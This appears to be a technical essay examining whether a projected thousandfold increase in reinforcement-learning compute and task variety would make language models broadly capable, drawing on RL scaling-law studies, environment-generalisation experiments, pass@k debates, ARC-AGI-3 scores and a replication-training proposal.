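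| Amount of work | Person-years | Continuous years |
|---|---|---|
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| Windows Server 2003, COCOMO with Wheeler's constants | 17,200 | 3,900 |
| Windows 1993 to 2003, team sizes | 18,500 to 27,400 | 4,200 to 6,300 |
| Mechanize projection before rounding | 26,300 | 6,000 |
| Linux Foundation projects, 2015 | 41,200 | 9,400 |
| Mechanize projection, rounded | 43,800 | 10,000 |
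| Fedora 9 | 59,400 | 13,600 |
| Windows Server 2003, COCOMO's hardest setting | 101,600 | 23,200 |

A decade of work on Windows is a much closer match for the 6,000 years than Red Hat 7.1 is. This doesn't make the projection more reliable, because the projection's range of 300 to 120,000 continuous years (about 1,300 to 526,000 person-years) includes every project in the table.

Familiarity with the code could move the comparison the other way. If the human times for 26,000 person-years of programming tasks came from outsiders, and people who knew the code were ten times faster, those people would need only 2,600 person-years, a third of the effort for Red Hat 7.1. A factor of ten is probably too large for long tasks, since learning the code takes up a smaller share of the time, but even a factor of three would almost cancel the error in units.

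### What the model is asked to do

The comparison does show how much work developers would give the model. Six thousand continuous years of tasks is about what several thousand people could do in a decade, which helps correct the impression that a few hundred extra exercises would be enough.

The 6,000-year figure is less accurate as a measure of the work "this will require of models", as Barnett and colleagues describe it, because the model attempts each task many times, whereas a software company writes its product once, though it may rewrite parts of it. With 16 rollouts in each of two epochs, 6,000 years of distinct tasks become 192,000 continuous years of practice, or about 840,000 person-years.

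The total also doesn't measure how much labour it takes to build the tasks. Barnett and colleagues propose training models to recreate existing software from a detailed specification. The original programmers have already done the work that task time measures, while the people who build the task have to write the specification and the tests. That could take far less time than writing the program did, or a large fraction of that time if the program's behaviour is hard to test.

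Total human time is also a poor measure of the skill a model would gain. Six thousand continuous years could consist of 631 million five-minute problems or 329,000 projects of 160 hours, and there is no reason to expect the two sets to teach the same things. METR (2026) notes that its own tasks are all self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. The developers of Windows had to keep 50 million lines of code working together while thousands of colleagues changed them, and a model could complete 26,000 person-years of separate exercises without ever having to do this.

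## Checking the projection against measured scaling laws

The Mechanize projection does not estimate how much better the model becomes. To predict that, researchers train models with small amounts of compute, fit a curve called a scaling law to the results, and extend it to larger amounts. Developers plan pretraining runs this way, but scaling laws for RL are newer and the extrapolation is large. The target of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is a thousand times R1-Zero's compute by the essay's figures, and about 30,000 times by the corrected estimate.

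### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how performance grows during RL. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 52,000 maths problems. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems from the same collection that they had kept out of training. After an early phase, the pass rate *R* followed an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

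*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ *C*)ᴮ)

*C* is the compute used so far, here in chip-hours, and *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as training continues. The total gain is *A* − *R*₀, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of it. A larger exponent *B* makes the curve steeper, so the model makes most of its gain over a narrower range of compute.

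The largest run took 100,000 chip-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to results up to 50,000 hours and got *A* = 0.645, *B* = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. The rest of the run stayed close to the curve. At 100,000 hours, the predicted share of the total gain is 1 ÷ (1 + (10,909 ÷ 100,000)^1.70) = 1 ÷ 1.023, or 97.7%.

| Chip-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,909 | 50% |
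| 20,000 | 74% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 97.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

After 100,000 hours, only 2.3% of the gain remains. The total gain can't exceed 64.5 percentage points, so at most 1.5 points remain. That is less than the 2-point error margin Khatri and colleagues estimated from three repeated runs. By this curve, a thousand times more compute on the same problems would add almost nothing.

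Under the sigmoid, the model reaches 97% of the total gain at 80,000 hours, whereas a straight-line extrapolation would give 126%, well above the ceiling. The straight-line figure assumes that the fourfold increase from 20,000 to 80,000 hours adds the same 53 points as the fourfold increase from 5,000 to 20,000.

The projected ceiling also depends on which type of levelling-off curve is fitted. Khatri and colleagues tried a power law, the usual choice in pretraining, as well as a sigmoid. Fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, the power law gave a ceiling of 100%, which would imply that the model could eventually solve every problem. Without the results below 5,000 hours, it gave a ceiling of 74%. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times.

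### What raises the ceiling

The curve describes one model practising a fixed set of problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by repeating the problems. At five minutes per problem, the set added up to about half a year of task time, however long they trained. Barnett and colleagues want to spend the extra compute on new tasks, so this ceiling doesn't apply directly to their proposal. But supporting the proposal would require measuring how the ceiling changes as the number of tasks grows. Khatri and colleagues leave to future work a law that includes the amount of training data.

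They did find other ways to raise the ceiling.

| Run | *A* | *B* | C_mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per response instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (17 billion active weights) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

The larger model outperformed the smaller one using a sixth as much RL compute. Longer responses and larger batches slowed training at first but led to a better final result. At 5,000 hours, the standard run had made 79% of its total gain, while the run with longer responses had made only 18%. A developer who compared them at that point would probably have abandoned the run that ended up better.

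Khatri and colleagues also tested changes to the training algorithm, starting from a basic recipe similar to GRPO. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, raised the ceiling substantially. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Skipping problems on which every rollout got the same score helped too. How the algorithm averages the loss or normalises the advantages mainly affected speed. They also list retiring problems that the model already solves 90% of the time, and generating rollouts continuously while the weights update, as mainly affecting speed, but their own tests suggest that both raised the ceiling somewhat.

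The ScaleRL recipe combined the best choices. When each choice was undone in turn, the ceiling stayed within the error margin, and most of the changes only slowed training. Some choices that raise the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore add little to a strong one, so it is risky to assume that an improvement measured in one laboratory's training will carry over to another's.

One run trained on maths and code together. Each subject had its own curve, with a ceiling of 0.595 for maths and 0.615 for code, and the code curve was much less steep. Training on maths alone gave a ceiling of 0.610. The difference from 0.595 is within the error margin, so adding code made no clear difference to the maths ceiling. Two subjects are too few to predict what happens with thousands of environments, but a single curve is unlikely to describe them all.

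### More problems or more rollouts

In their experiments on dividing a compute budget, Cheng and colleagues counted compute in rollouts:

total rollouts = problems per step × group size × number of steps

A step of 8,192 rollouts could cover 1,024 problems with 8 rollouts each, or 32 problems with 256 each. On problems that the model could already solve fairly often, 8 rollouts per problem worked better in short runs and 256 worked better in long ones. Hard problems showed no such clear pattern. The number of rollouts per problem, or group size, mattered more than the number of problems per step. On the easier problems, varying the group size changed the validation score by 9.2%, compared with 1.9% for varying the problems per step. On hard problems the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%. Cheng and colleagues recommend first choosing a group size that suits the budget, then using the fewest problems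 per step that keep training stable and using the rest of the budget for more steps.

Khatri and colleagues found little effect from group size when they kept the total batch fixed, but they only compared groups of 8 to 32. Cheng and colleagues tested groups of up to 2,048, and their experiments took about 120,000 chip-hours across three base models.

Task time depends on the number of distinct problems in the training set, not the number of problems per step. If a developer used part of a thousandfold increase in compute to raise the group size from 16 to 512, and kept the same number of epochs, the number of distinct problems could grow only 31-fold.

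An average score can also hide losses. Some problems that the model initially solved 30 to 60% of the time had a success rate near zero by the end of training, because updates that helped with other problems made the model worse at these. Larger groups spread the improvement more evenly. Training only on very hard problems made the model forget how to solve easier ones, but mixing in some easier problems largely prevented this. A developer who trains on thousands of environments would have to check each one for such losses.

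### Longer tasks and later rewards

None of these experiments tested tasks that take people weeks. An older forecasting method does include the length of time before a model finds out whether an action was good. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the compute needed to train a model that would transform the economy:

training compute = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*ᵅ

*F* is the FLOP the model uses per subjective second, meaning a second of work at human speed. *H* is the effective horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience the model needs before it gets useful feedback on its actions. The effective horizon is unrelated to METR's time horizon. *K* × *P*ᵅ is the number of effective horizons needed to train a model with *P* weights.

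Cotra's median estimates were about 10³¹ FLOP for horizons of minutes or less, 3 × 10³⁴ for hours and 10³⁸ for years, each more than a thousand times the one before. Even the lowest is about 17,000 times the Mechanize target. She assumed a model with around 300 trillion weights, based on the human brain, so her totals aren't comparable with a projection for today's models. But the effect of *H* doesn't depend on that assumption. If the effective horizon grew in proportion to task length, going from five-minute to 160-hour tasks would multiply the required compute by 1,920.

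In Cotra's forecast, the horizon can differ from the length of the task. A customer service call may last several minutes, but much of what a model has to learn for it, such as writing grammatical English, can be judged almost word by word. She thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible and called it her largest source of uncertainty. A later review, described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that she had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Faster growth makes a given amount of training affordable sooner but doesn't help determine *H*.

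Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of the horizon in a deliberately simple setting. Their model labelled handwritten digits and got a reward after each correct label. They then changed the algorithm so that it credited each label with the rewards for later ones too, over horizons of 1 to 256 steps. The longer the horizon, the more irrelevant rewards influenced each update. Theory predicted that the practice needed for a given accuracy would be the sum of a fixed part and a part proportional to the horizon:

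practice needed = *a* + *b* × horizon

The results for reaching 99% accuracy fitted this formula well, except at the shortest horizons and with larger models. Under it, the amount of practice needed grows more slowly than the horizon at first, then almost in proportion to it once the fixed part becomes negligible. The next table applies the formula to tasks that lengthen from five minutes to 40 or 160 hours, assuming the horizon grows in proportion to task length.

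| Fixed part as a share of practice on five-minute tasks | Increase for 40-hour tasks | Increase for 160-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480-fold | 1,920-fold |
| 50% | 240-fold | 960-fold |
| 90% | 49-fold | 193-fold |
| 99% | 6-fold | 20-fold |

If none of the practice were fixed, moving to 160-hour tasks would require more than the entire thousandfold increase in the original projection. If 90% were fixed, the move would still require a 193-fold increase, leaving about a fivefold increase for everything else. Looking only at total task time can obscure this, because 6,000 years is enough for only about four times as many 160-hour projects as R1 had reasoning tasks.

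Nobody knows how large the fixed share is for a language model doing office work or programming. Hilton and colleagues say it is unclear whether the fixed part ever becomes negligible in realistic tasks. In their test, each digit was independent of the one before, so the model never had to explore or plan steps that depended on each other. On real tasks, delayed rewards are often also rare. A comment on the forum post *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* explains that the fixed part makes compute requirements lower than simple proportion would suggest, but that rare rewards could raise them again. The amount of training needed can also differ greatly between tasks. A model of the same size needed about 2,000 times more training on the video game Dota 2 than on the digits with a horizon of one step.

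Developers can also shorten the effective horizon by scoring parts of a long project separately, or by doing most of the training on short tasks and only the last part on long ones, as *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues' result in support of a similar approach for language-model agents, in which the agent's current competence determines how many interactions it is allowed. If such methods work well, the extra training needed for month-long tasks could be nearer the bottom of the table than the top.

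### How far ahead the predictions reach

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) ran the longest-range test of a scaling law among these studies in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained small networks from scratch on two video games, the shooter Starpilot and Craftax, which involves exploration and combat. They fitted laws to runs of up to 10¹⁷ FLOP, then tested them at ten and a hundred times as much compute.

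Their predictions depended heavily on how they measured performance. Mean return, the average score in a game, extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and didn't even fit the existing data well in Craftax. Game scores are an uneven measure of skill. Hilton and colleagues point out that scoring 5 or 10 in Starpilot takes some ability to aim and dodge, but going on to 15 or 20 takes little more skill.

Zheng and colleagues got much better predictions from Elo, a rating system used in chess. They ran the trained agents separately on the same levels, compared every pair, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and calculated ratings from the wins. The ratings rose by about 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. An agent rated 241 points higher than another should beat it on about 80% of levels.

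| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 | +41 |
| Starpilot, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 | +80 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 | −45 |
| Craftax, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 | +81 |

An error of 80 points is modest, since an agent that matched the prediction would beat the real one on 61% of levels. But both predictions at 10¹⁹ FLOP were too high. In Craftax, the agents sized according to the law gained only 123 points from the last tenfold increase, about half the predicted amount. One shortfall doesn't establish that progress was levelling off, but extending the straight line another thousandfold would be unwise. Elo also only compares agents with each other, so it doesn't measure what an agent can do. A forecast of broad capability would also need an absolute measure, such as success on a fixed set of tasks.

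A smooth overall trend in Craftax also hid a temporary reversal. When two networks of different sizes were compared at equal compute, the larger one did better at a small budget and a large one, but the smaller one did better at a budget in between. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were giving up fighting, which they had learned first, while they learned to enter the dungeon, which earned more. They doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment.

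Extra compute is best split between a larger network and more experience. In Starpilot, the best network size grew roughly as compute to the power 0.44. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute would support a network about 21 times larger, trained on about 48 times as much experience. A language model's size is fixed before RL begins, but a laboratory that plans pretraining and RL together faces the same choice.

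| Law | Fitted up to | Extended to | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion weights | 50,000 chip-hours | 100,000 chip-hours | 2 |
| ScaleRL, larger model | 16,000 chip-hours | 45,000 chip-hours | 2.8 |
| Elo in the two games | 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 100 |
| Mechanize projection | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, untested | 1,000 |

These results don't support a forecast of performance at a thousand times the reference run's compute. For language models, the predictions hold over a two- or threefold increase in compute, while a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, though on faster chips, so the best-measured curve ends at roughly the scale where the projection begins. The results don't rule out the projection either, since nobody in these studies increased the number and variety of tasks along with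 the compute.

The laws also predict performance only on tasks like those used in training. Zheng and colleagues tested on held-out levels of the same two games, and Khatri and colleagues tested on held-out problems from the same collection. In some of the small-batch runs by Khatri and colleagues, the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising after results on separate benchmarks had stalled.

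## Testing whether more training tasks improve performance on new ones

The estimate by Barnett and colleagues depends on skills carrying over from thousands of training environments to new kinds of task. To test this, researchers can train copies of one model on different numbers of tasks, using the same amount of compute for each copy, then compare them on tasks that none of them trained on. OpenAI did this with video games several years before the first reasoning models.

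### Levels of a video game

In 2018 OpenAI released CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so their number is unlimited. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* trained eight agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and a ninth on a new level for every attempt. Each agent made roughly two million attempts, which is about 20,000 per level with 100 levels and about 125 per level with 16,000.

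The researchers then tested the agents on new levels. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much better on the levels they had practised than on new ones, and some gap remained even at 16,000. The agent that never repeated a level did best. The number of levels needed also depended on the network design and the game. A different network design generalised much better from every training set, and in a maze game a sizeable gap remained at 20,000 levels.

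OpenAI later extended the test to 16 games in its Procgen benchmark. Cobbe, Hesse, Hilton and Schulman (2020) found that agents needed up to about 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

These figures don't carry over directly to language models. The agents were small networks trained from scratch, while a pretrained model may need far fewer examples of each kind of task. The new levels also came from the same game, so the experiments didn't test whether training on CoinRun helps with a different game.

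### What to measure

A complete test has to measure generalisation both to new tasks from the same source as the training tasks, such as new CoinRun levels, and to tasks from a different source, such as another game or profession. A single held-out score is not enough, because a model can do well at new levels and still fail at new games.

A scaling law for generalisation would fix a level of held-out performance and measure how much compute a model needs to reach it as the tasks become more complex. Tasks can become more complex by having more situations, more possible actions, or more sets of rules and goals. In the simplest case, an agent has one fixed action for each situation in each game, and the number of possible strategies is

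actions^(situations × games)

A game with 10 situations and 4 actions in each has about a million strategies, and two such games have about a trillion combinations of strategies. The compute needed shouldn't grow nearly that fast, because a neural network treats similar situations alike. Experiments are needed to measure how fast it does grow.

Scores on different tasks also need a common scale, for example with random play at 0 and the best known play at 1. The average can hide tasks on which a model does very badly, so anyone who wants competence at everything should also look at the lowest tenth of scores. Researchers should vary the number of problems separately from the number of kinds of problem. This would show how many extra problems help as much as one extra kind, and a developer could use that estimate to decide how to divide a year of task time between the two.

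### Adding environments

For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 environments by hand, including list sorting, Sudoku and integration. Each environment generates as many problems as the training run needs, and adds harder ones once the model solves 90% of the hardest current problems. This allows a fairer comparison between models trained on different numbers of environments. If difficulty were fixed, a model trained on very few environments could stop improving simply because it had mastered all their problems.

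Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, using the same setup each time. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion weights. All four did better on the held-out environments after training on more of the others.

Task time alone would miss this difference, because one environment can generate any number of problems.

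Zeng and colleagues also tested the method on a model that had nearly stopped improving after more than 20,000 chip-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training it on all 400 environments took about 1,100 chip-hours and raised its average score on six benchmarks of maths, code and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing with the original problems for 3,600 chip-hours raised the score by 0.49 points. The new environments were clearly the better use of compute, but the gain was far from a jump in broad capability like GPT-3's.

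Several teams have run similar tests on agents that use tools. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made the agent much worse at the test tasks, 100 environments brought large gains, and 526 brought more. In *Agent-World* (2026), increasing the number of training environments from 0 to 1,978 raised the average score on four tests from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains after 500 environments. About half of that rise came from a web search test, where the score rose from 7.0% to 47.0%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports steady improvement from 50 to 75 to 85 environments.

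| Experiment | Training environments | Result on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | 1, 4, 16, 256 | Better with each increase |
| *Agent World Model* | 10, 100, 526 | Much worse at 10, then large gains |
| *Agent-World* | 0 to 1,978 | 18.4% to 38.5%, slower after 500 |
| *EnvFactory* | 50, 75, 85 | Better with each increase |

The direction is the same in all four, but the agent experiments are hard to interpret. The full *Agent World Model* collection has 1,000 environments and 10,000 tasks. At that ratio, 10 environments hold only about 100 tasks, so the poor result could be due to too few tasks rather than too few environments. *EnvFactory* interprets the smaller gain after 75 environments as a sign of diminishing returns, but that step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the previous step. Its models were also fine-tuned on worked examples before RL, so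 the gains don't come from RL alone.

A comparison in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) avoids the first problem by fixing the number of tasks. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20,000 coding problems, either all from one environment or split among four. The model trained on four environments did better on maths tests, which were outside the training domain.

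### Separating tasks, environments and attempts

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) have come closest to the full test in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They separately varied the number of environments, distinct tasks and rollouts, each over a 32-fold range. In the runs that varied environments or tasks, every model had 1,000 updates on 256,000 task-environment pairs, with eight rollouts per pair. Compute was therefore almost constant, and only the variety of environments or tasks changed.

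They defined loss as the negative logarithm of the success rate on held-out tasks and fitted the curve

loss = *K* × *D*^(−α) + *L*∞

*D* is the number of environments, tasks or rollouts, *L*∞ is the loss that remains however large *D* becomes, and α measures how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as *D* grows. The table gives results for a model with 8 billion weights on maths and code.

| Quantity increased | α | Fall in the removable loss with each doubling |
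|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 25% |
| Distinct tasks | 0.26 | 16% |
| Rollouts per pairing | 0.11 | 7% |

These exponents imply that doubling the number of environments would reduce loss about as much as using three times as many tasks or 13 times as many rollouts, if increasing each could remove the same total amount of loss. The three ranked in the same order in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and domain that He and colleagues tried. They also found that adding tasks had almost no effect when there were few environments.

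The benefit of adding environments depends heavily on how different they are. In maths and code, the environments were variants of one Python server that differed, for example, in whether they kept variables between steps. In software engineering, He and colleagues could separate the effect of such variants from that of new codebases. They compared training on 64 variants of one codebase with training on 8 variants of each of 8 codebases. The success rate at fixing bugs in unfamiliar codebases was 18.0% with one training codebase and 26.1% with eight. Changing only the random seed of an existing environment had almost no effect, with an α of 0.07. A year of task time spread over many codebases is therefore probably much more useful than a year spent on one.

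These curves may be unreliable if extended very far. In a calibration run before the main experiments, He and colleagues doubled the number of environments three times, from 64 to 512, and the success rate rose by 2.3 points, then 0.8, then 0.3. If α were 0.41, each gain would have been about three-quarters of the one before. The differences are small enough to be noise, but they could also mean the benefit of variety runs out sooner than the fitted curve implies.

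The experiments were also very small. At five minutes each, the 10,240 tasks used in most of the maths and coding runs amount to 36 days of continuous work. The largest compute budget was about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/260 of the best estimate for R1-Zero.

He and colleagues used their curves to calculate the best way to divide a budget. They found that the number of tasks should grow as the budget to the power 0.27, and the number of environments as the budget to the power 0.34. If the budget grew a thousandfold, there would be about 6.5 times as many tasks and 10 times as many environments, and the rest of the increase would go to a larger model and more rollouts. R1's nine months of task time would then grow to about five years. The simple proportion used by Barnett and colleagues would instead multiply task time by 1,000. Five years is not a serious forecast, because the exponents come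 from a 32-fold range of budgets and the budget includes the cost of making the tasks. But it suggests that putting all the extra compute into new tasks may not be best.

### Transfer to other domains

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion weights either on 3,000 examples from one of six domains or on all 18,000 examples together. Performance on maths, code and science improved even when the training came from another domain. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and questions about tables improved much less unless the model trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already covered maths, code and science thoroughly, so almost any RL could bring those skills out.

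Training on all six domains together did about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. This is encouraging because it means the domains did not interfere with each other. It is weaker evidence that training on one domain improved performance in the others, because the mixed run had six times as many examples as each single-domain run.

The researchers then trained a model called Guru on 92,000 examples from the six domains and compared it with models trained from the same base by RL mainly on maths and science. They also included two tests, IFEval and LiveBench, to represent unseen domains. The table shows some of the scores for models with 7 billion weights.

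| Test | One of Guru's training domains? | Guru | Best of three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra Puzzle (logic) | Yes | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| HiTab (tables) | Yes | 74.2 | 54.4 |
| MATH500 (maths) | Yes | 77.3 | 87.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | No | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | No | 18.6 | 19.8 |

Guru's large advantages were on the kinds of tasks it was trained on. On the two unseen tests, it did slightly worse than a rival model with narrower training. The larger Guru, with 32 billion weights, led on both, by 0.2 points on IFEval and 5.5 on LiveBench. Six domains may be far too few to produce the effect Barnett and colleagues predict, but this result looks more like the benefit of covering more domains than of transfer to new ones.

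RL can also make a model worse at tasks outside its training. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues removed the easier problems from the maths training, scores on two hard maths tests rose by about 6 points, but the score on HumanEval, a fairly easy coding test, fell by 9.2 points. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) tested agents on household tasks, online shopping, a box-pushing puzzle and science experiments. RL on one of these often lowered success on the others.

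The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many other tests one improved while the other declined.

They explain this with a simplified theory in which a model picks a strategy and then carries it out. RL keeps the strategies that worked on the most training problems, giving more weight to problems similar to the new one, and drops the rest. The remaining strategies keep the same proportions relative to one another. Suppose a model initially uses strategy A on 50% of attempts at a new kind of problem, B on 30% and C on 20%, and training leaves only A and B. Success then rises from 30% to 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8) if B is the strategy that works, but falls from 20% to zero if it is C. The same training can therefore help with one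 new task and hurt performance on another. On this theory, more varied training could help by keeping more strategies in use.

Developers of large open-weight models report better results. Xiaomi trained a model on more than 100,000 coding tasks, and its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) claims that the improvement carried over to other agentic tasks, maths and general reasoning. In a test for *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek applied RL to a fine-tuned model using only artificially generated agentic tasks, and the model improved substantially on three outside benchmarks of tool use. These results matter because the models are much larger than those in most academic experiments. But tool-use benchmarks closely resemble tool-use training, and neither developer's test varied the number of environments while holding compute fixed.

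Together, the experiments support a modest version of the assumption. More varied training helps with new tasks of a similar kind, usually more than extra practice on old tasks does. It helps less in distant domains and can hurt performance there.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

Researchers also disagree about what RL gives a model in the first place. It may teach new abilities, or it may make a model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

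pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1%, but its pass@1,024 is 64%. If RL raised its pass@1 to 50%, the ability would look new to a user, even though the original model already had it in some form.

Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL improved pass@1 but not pass@k for large *k*. They concluded that current methods do not give a model fundamentally new reasoning abilities. Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that much longer training produced strategies the original model failed to find even in a very large number of attempts. This happened mainly in areas where the original model was weak.

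Later experiments support one side or the other depending on the model and the task. On problems from AIME, a maths competition, the smaller Guru model lost its advantage over its base model at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The larger model stayed ahead of its base model throughout the range tested, and both models did so on the Zebra Puzzle. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also found that making the model's outputs more random improved its results at large *k*. A low pass@k may therefore mean only that a model's attempts have become too similar.

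After maths training, the Qwen model tested by Cheng, Huang and colleagues usually had a higher pass@1 and a lower pass@1,024 on maths tests. But on BoxNet, a task it could rarely do before, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. They also compared the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24, but 12.7% of its answers followed a strategy missing from the original model's answers to the same question. Those strategies may not have been new, because a strategy that the original model used 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

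How much RL a developer needs depends partly on whether RL adds new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. If it only makes them reliable, pretraining sets the limit, and a fairly small amount of RL on each kind of task might be enough to approach it. Thousands of years of task time would then be worthwhile only if the base model had a great many half-formed abilities to make reliable. Greater reliability could still bring large gains, especially on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 82% of the time.

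If RL can create abilities, broad capability probably requires more RL, because the best evidence that it can comes from long training runs. The second version of the ProRL model, which has only 1.5 billion weights, received more than 20,000 chip-hours of RL, about five times as many as R1-Zero relative to model size. Guru's results also suggest that a model needs practice in each domain that pretraining covered poorly, so the total amount of RL needed would grow with the number of such domains.

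This would support an estimate in the thousands of years, but the reason would be the number of domains to cover rather than the transfer that Barnett and colleagues expect. A laboratory that trained separately for every domain could end up with an equally useful model, but only if it left very few kinds of task untrained.

### ARC-AGI-3

Results from 2026 raise the question of whether the predicted change has already begun. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive games that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra. All three scores are on games that the foundation keeps private.

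Barnett and colleagues predicted this kind of change, so the rise from almost nothing to 62.7% in six months counts somewhat in their favour. The results also make it hard to argue that current models can't learn unfamiliar games. But we can't tell from the scores how the models acquired this ability.

The developers have not disclosed how many RL environments they used, how varied these were or how much compute the training took. The models may differ in size, pretraining and the length of their reasoning, any of which could have raised the scores. A developer who had seen the public examples could also have built hundreds of similar games and trained on them. Success on the hidden games would then show generalisation within a family of games, as when an agent trained on CoinRun completes new CoinRun levels, rather than generalisation to a new kind of task.

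Scores also depend on the harness, the program that connects a model to the games. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, without additional training, it scored 99.9% using a harness that relied on OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

Open experiments have reached the number of environments that Barnett and colleagues had in mind, without a sudden jump in performance. *Agent-World* used almost 2,000 environments, and its gains were slowing by that point. Those experiments used far less compute than a leading laboratory has, so a jump at larger scale is still possible. To attribute the ARC-AGI-3 results to variety in RL, a laboratory would have to run the equal-compute comparison on a leading model, keep anything resembling the games out of its training, and publish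 the scores.

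## Producing and paying for enough tasks

Six thousand continuous years of task time is about 52.6 million hours of skilled work. To train a model on that much, a laboratory needs enough tasks to fill those hours, each with a reliable automatic score. Pretraining could use text that people had already written for other reasons, but somebody has to build most RL tasks, and their price affects how many are worth having.

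### Replication training

Barnett and colleagues propose taking the tasks from existing software. In their method, called replication training, a model practises by rebuilding these programs, such as a small tool that encrypts files.

1. The task builder writes a detailed specification of what the tool does, including its options and error messages.
2. The builder keeps the original program as a reference and hides its source code from the model.
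3. The model writes its own version.
4. A set of tests runs both programs on the same inputs and compares the results. The rollout succeeds only if the two behave alike.

Barnett and colleagues would start with simple command-line tools and move on to websites, professional software and games. Software is plentiful online, as text was for pretraining. Scoring is objective because the new program either matches the reference or doesn't. Rebuilding a long program also exercises abilities that models often lacked in 2025, such as following instructions exactly for a long time and noticing their earlier mistakes.

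They concede that good tests take a lot of engineering. Replication is also artificial, since programmers seldom need an exact copy of existing software, though they sometimes do when moving old software to a new system. They don't expect the practice to teach management, or planning outside software. Replication would therefore supply a lot of task time from one profession, but the transfer experiments suggest that distant domains need their own practice.

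### Whole programs as tasks

Two benchmarks from 2026 use almost the same design. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) built one of them, *ProgramBench*, by turning 200 open-source programs into tasks, and an AI agent did most of the building. The agent compiles a program, runs it on varied inputs and records the program's behavior as tests, then keeps adding tests for code that none has reached yet. The pipeline discards any test that the original program fails or that a dummy program passes. The model being tested gets the usage instructions and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, so it can experiment to learn how the program should behave.

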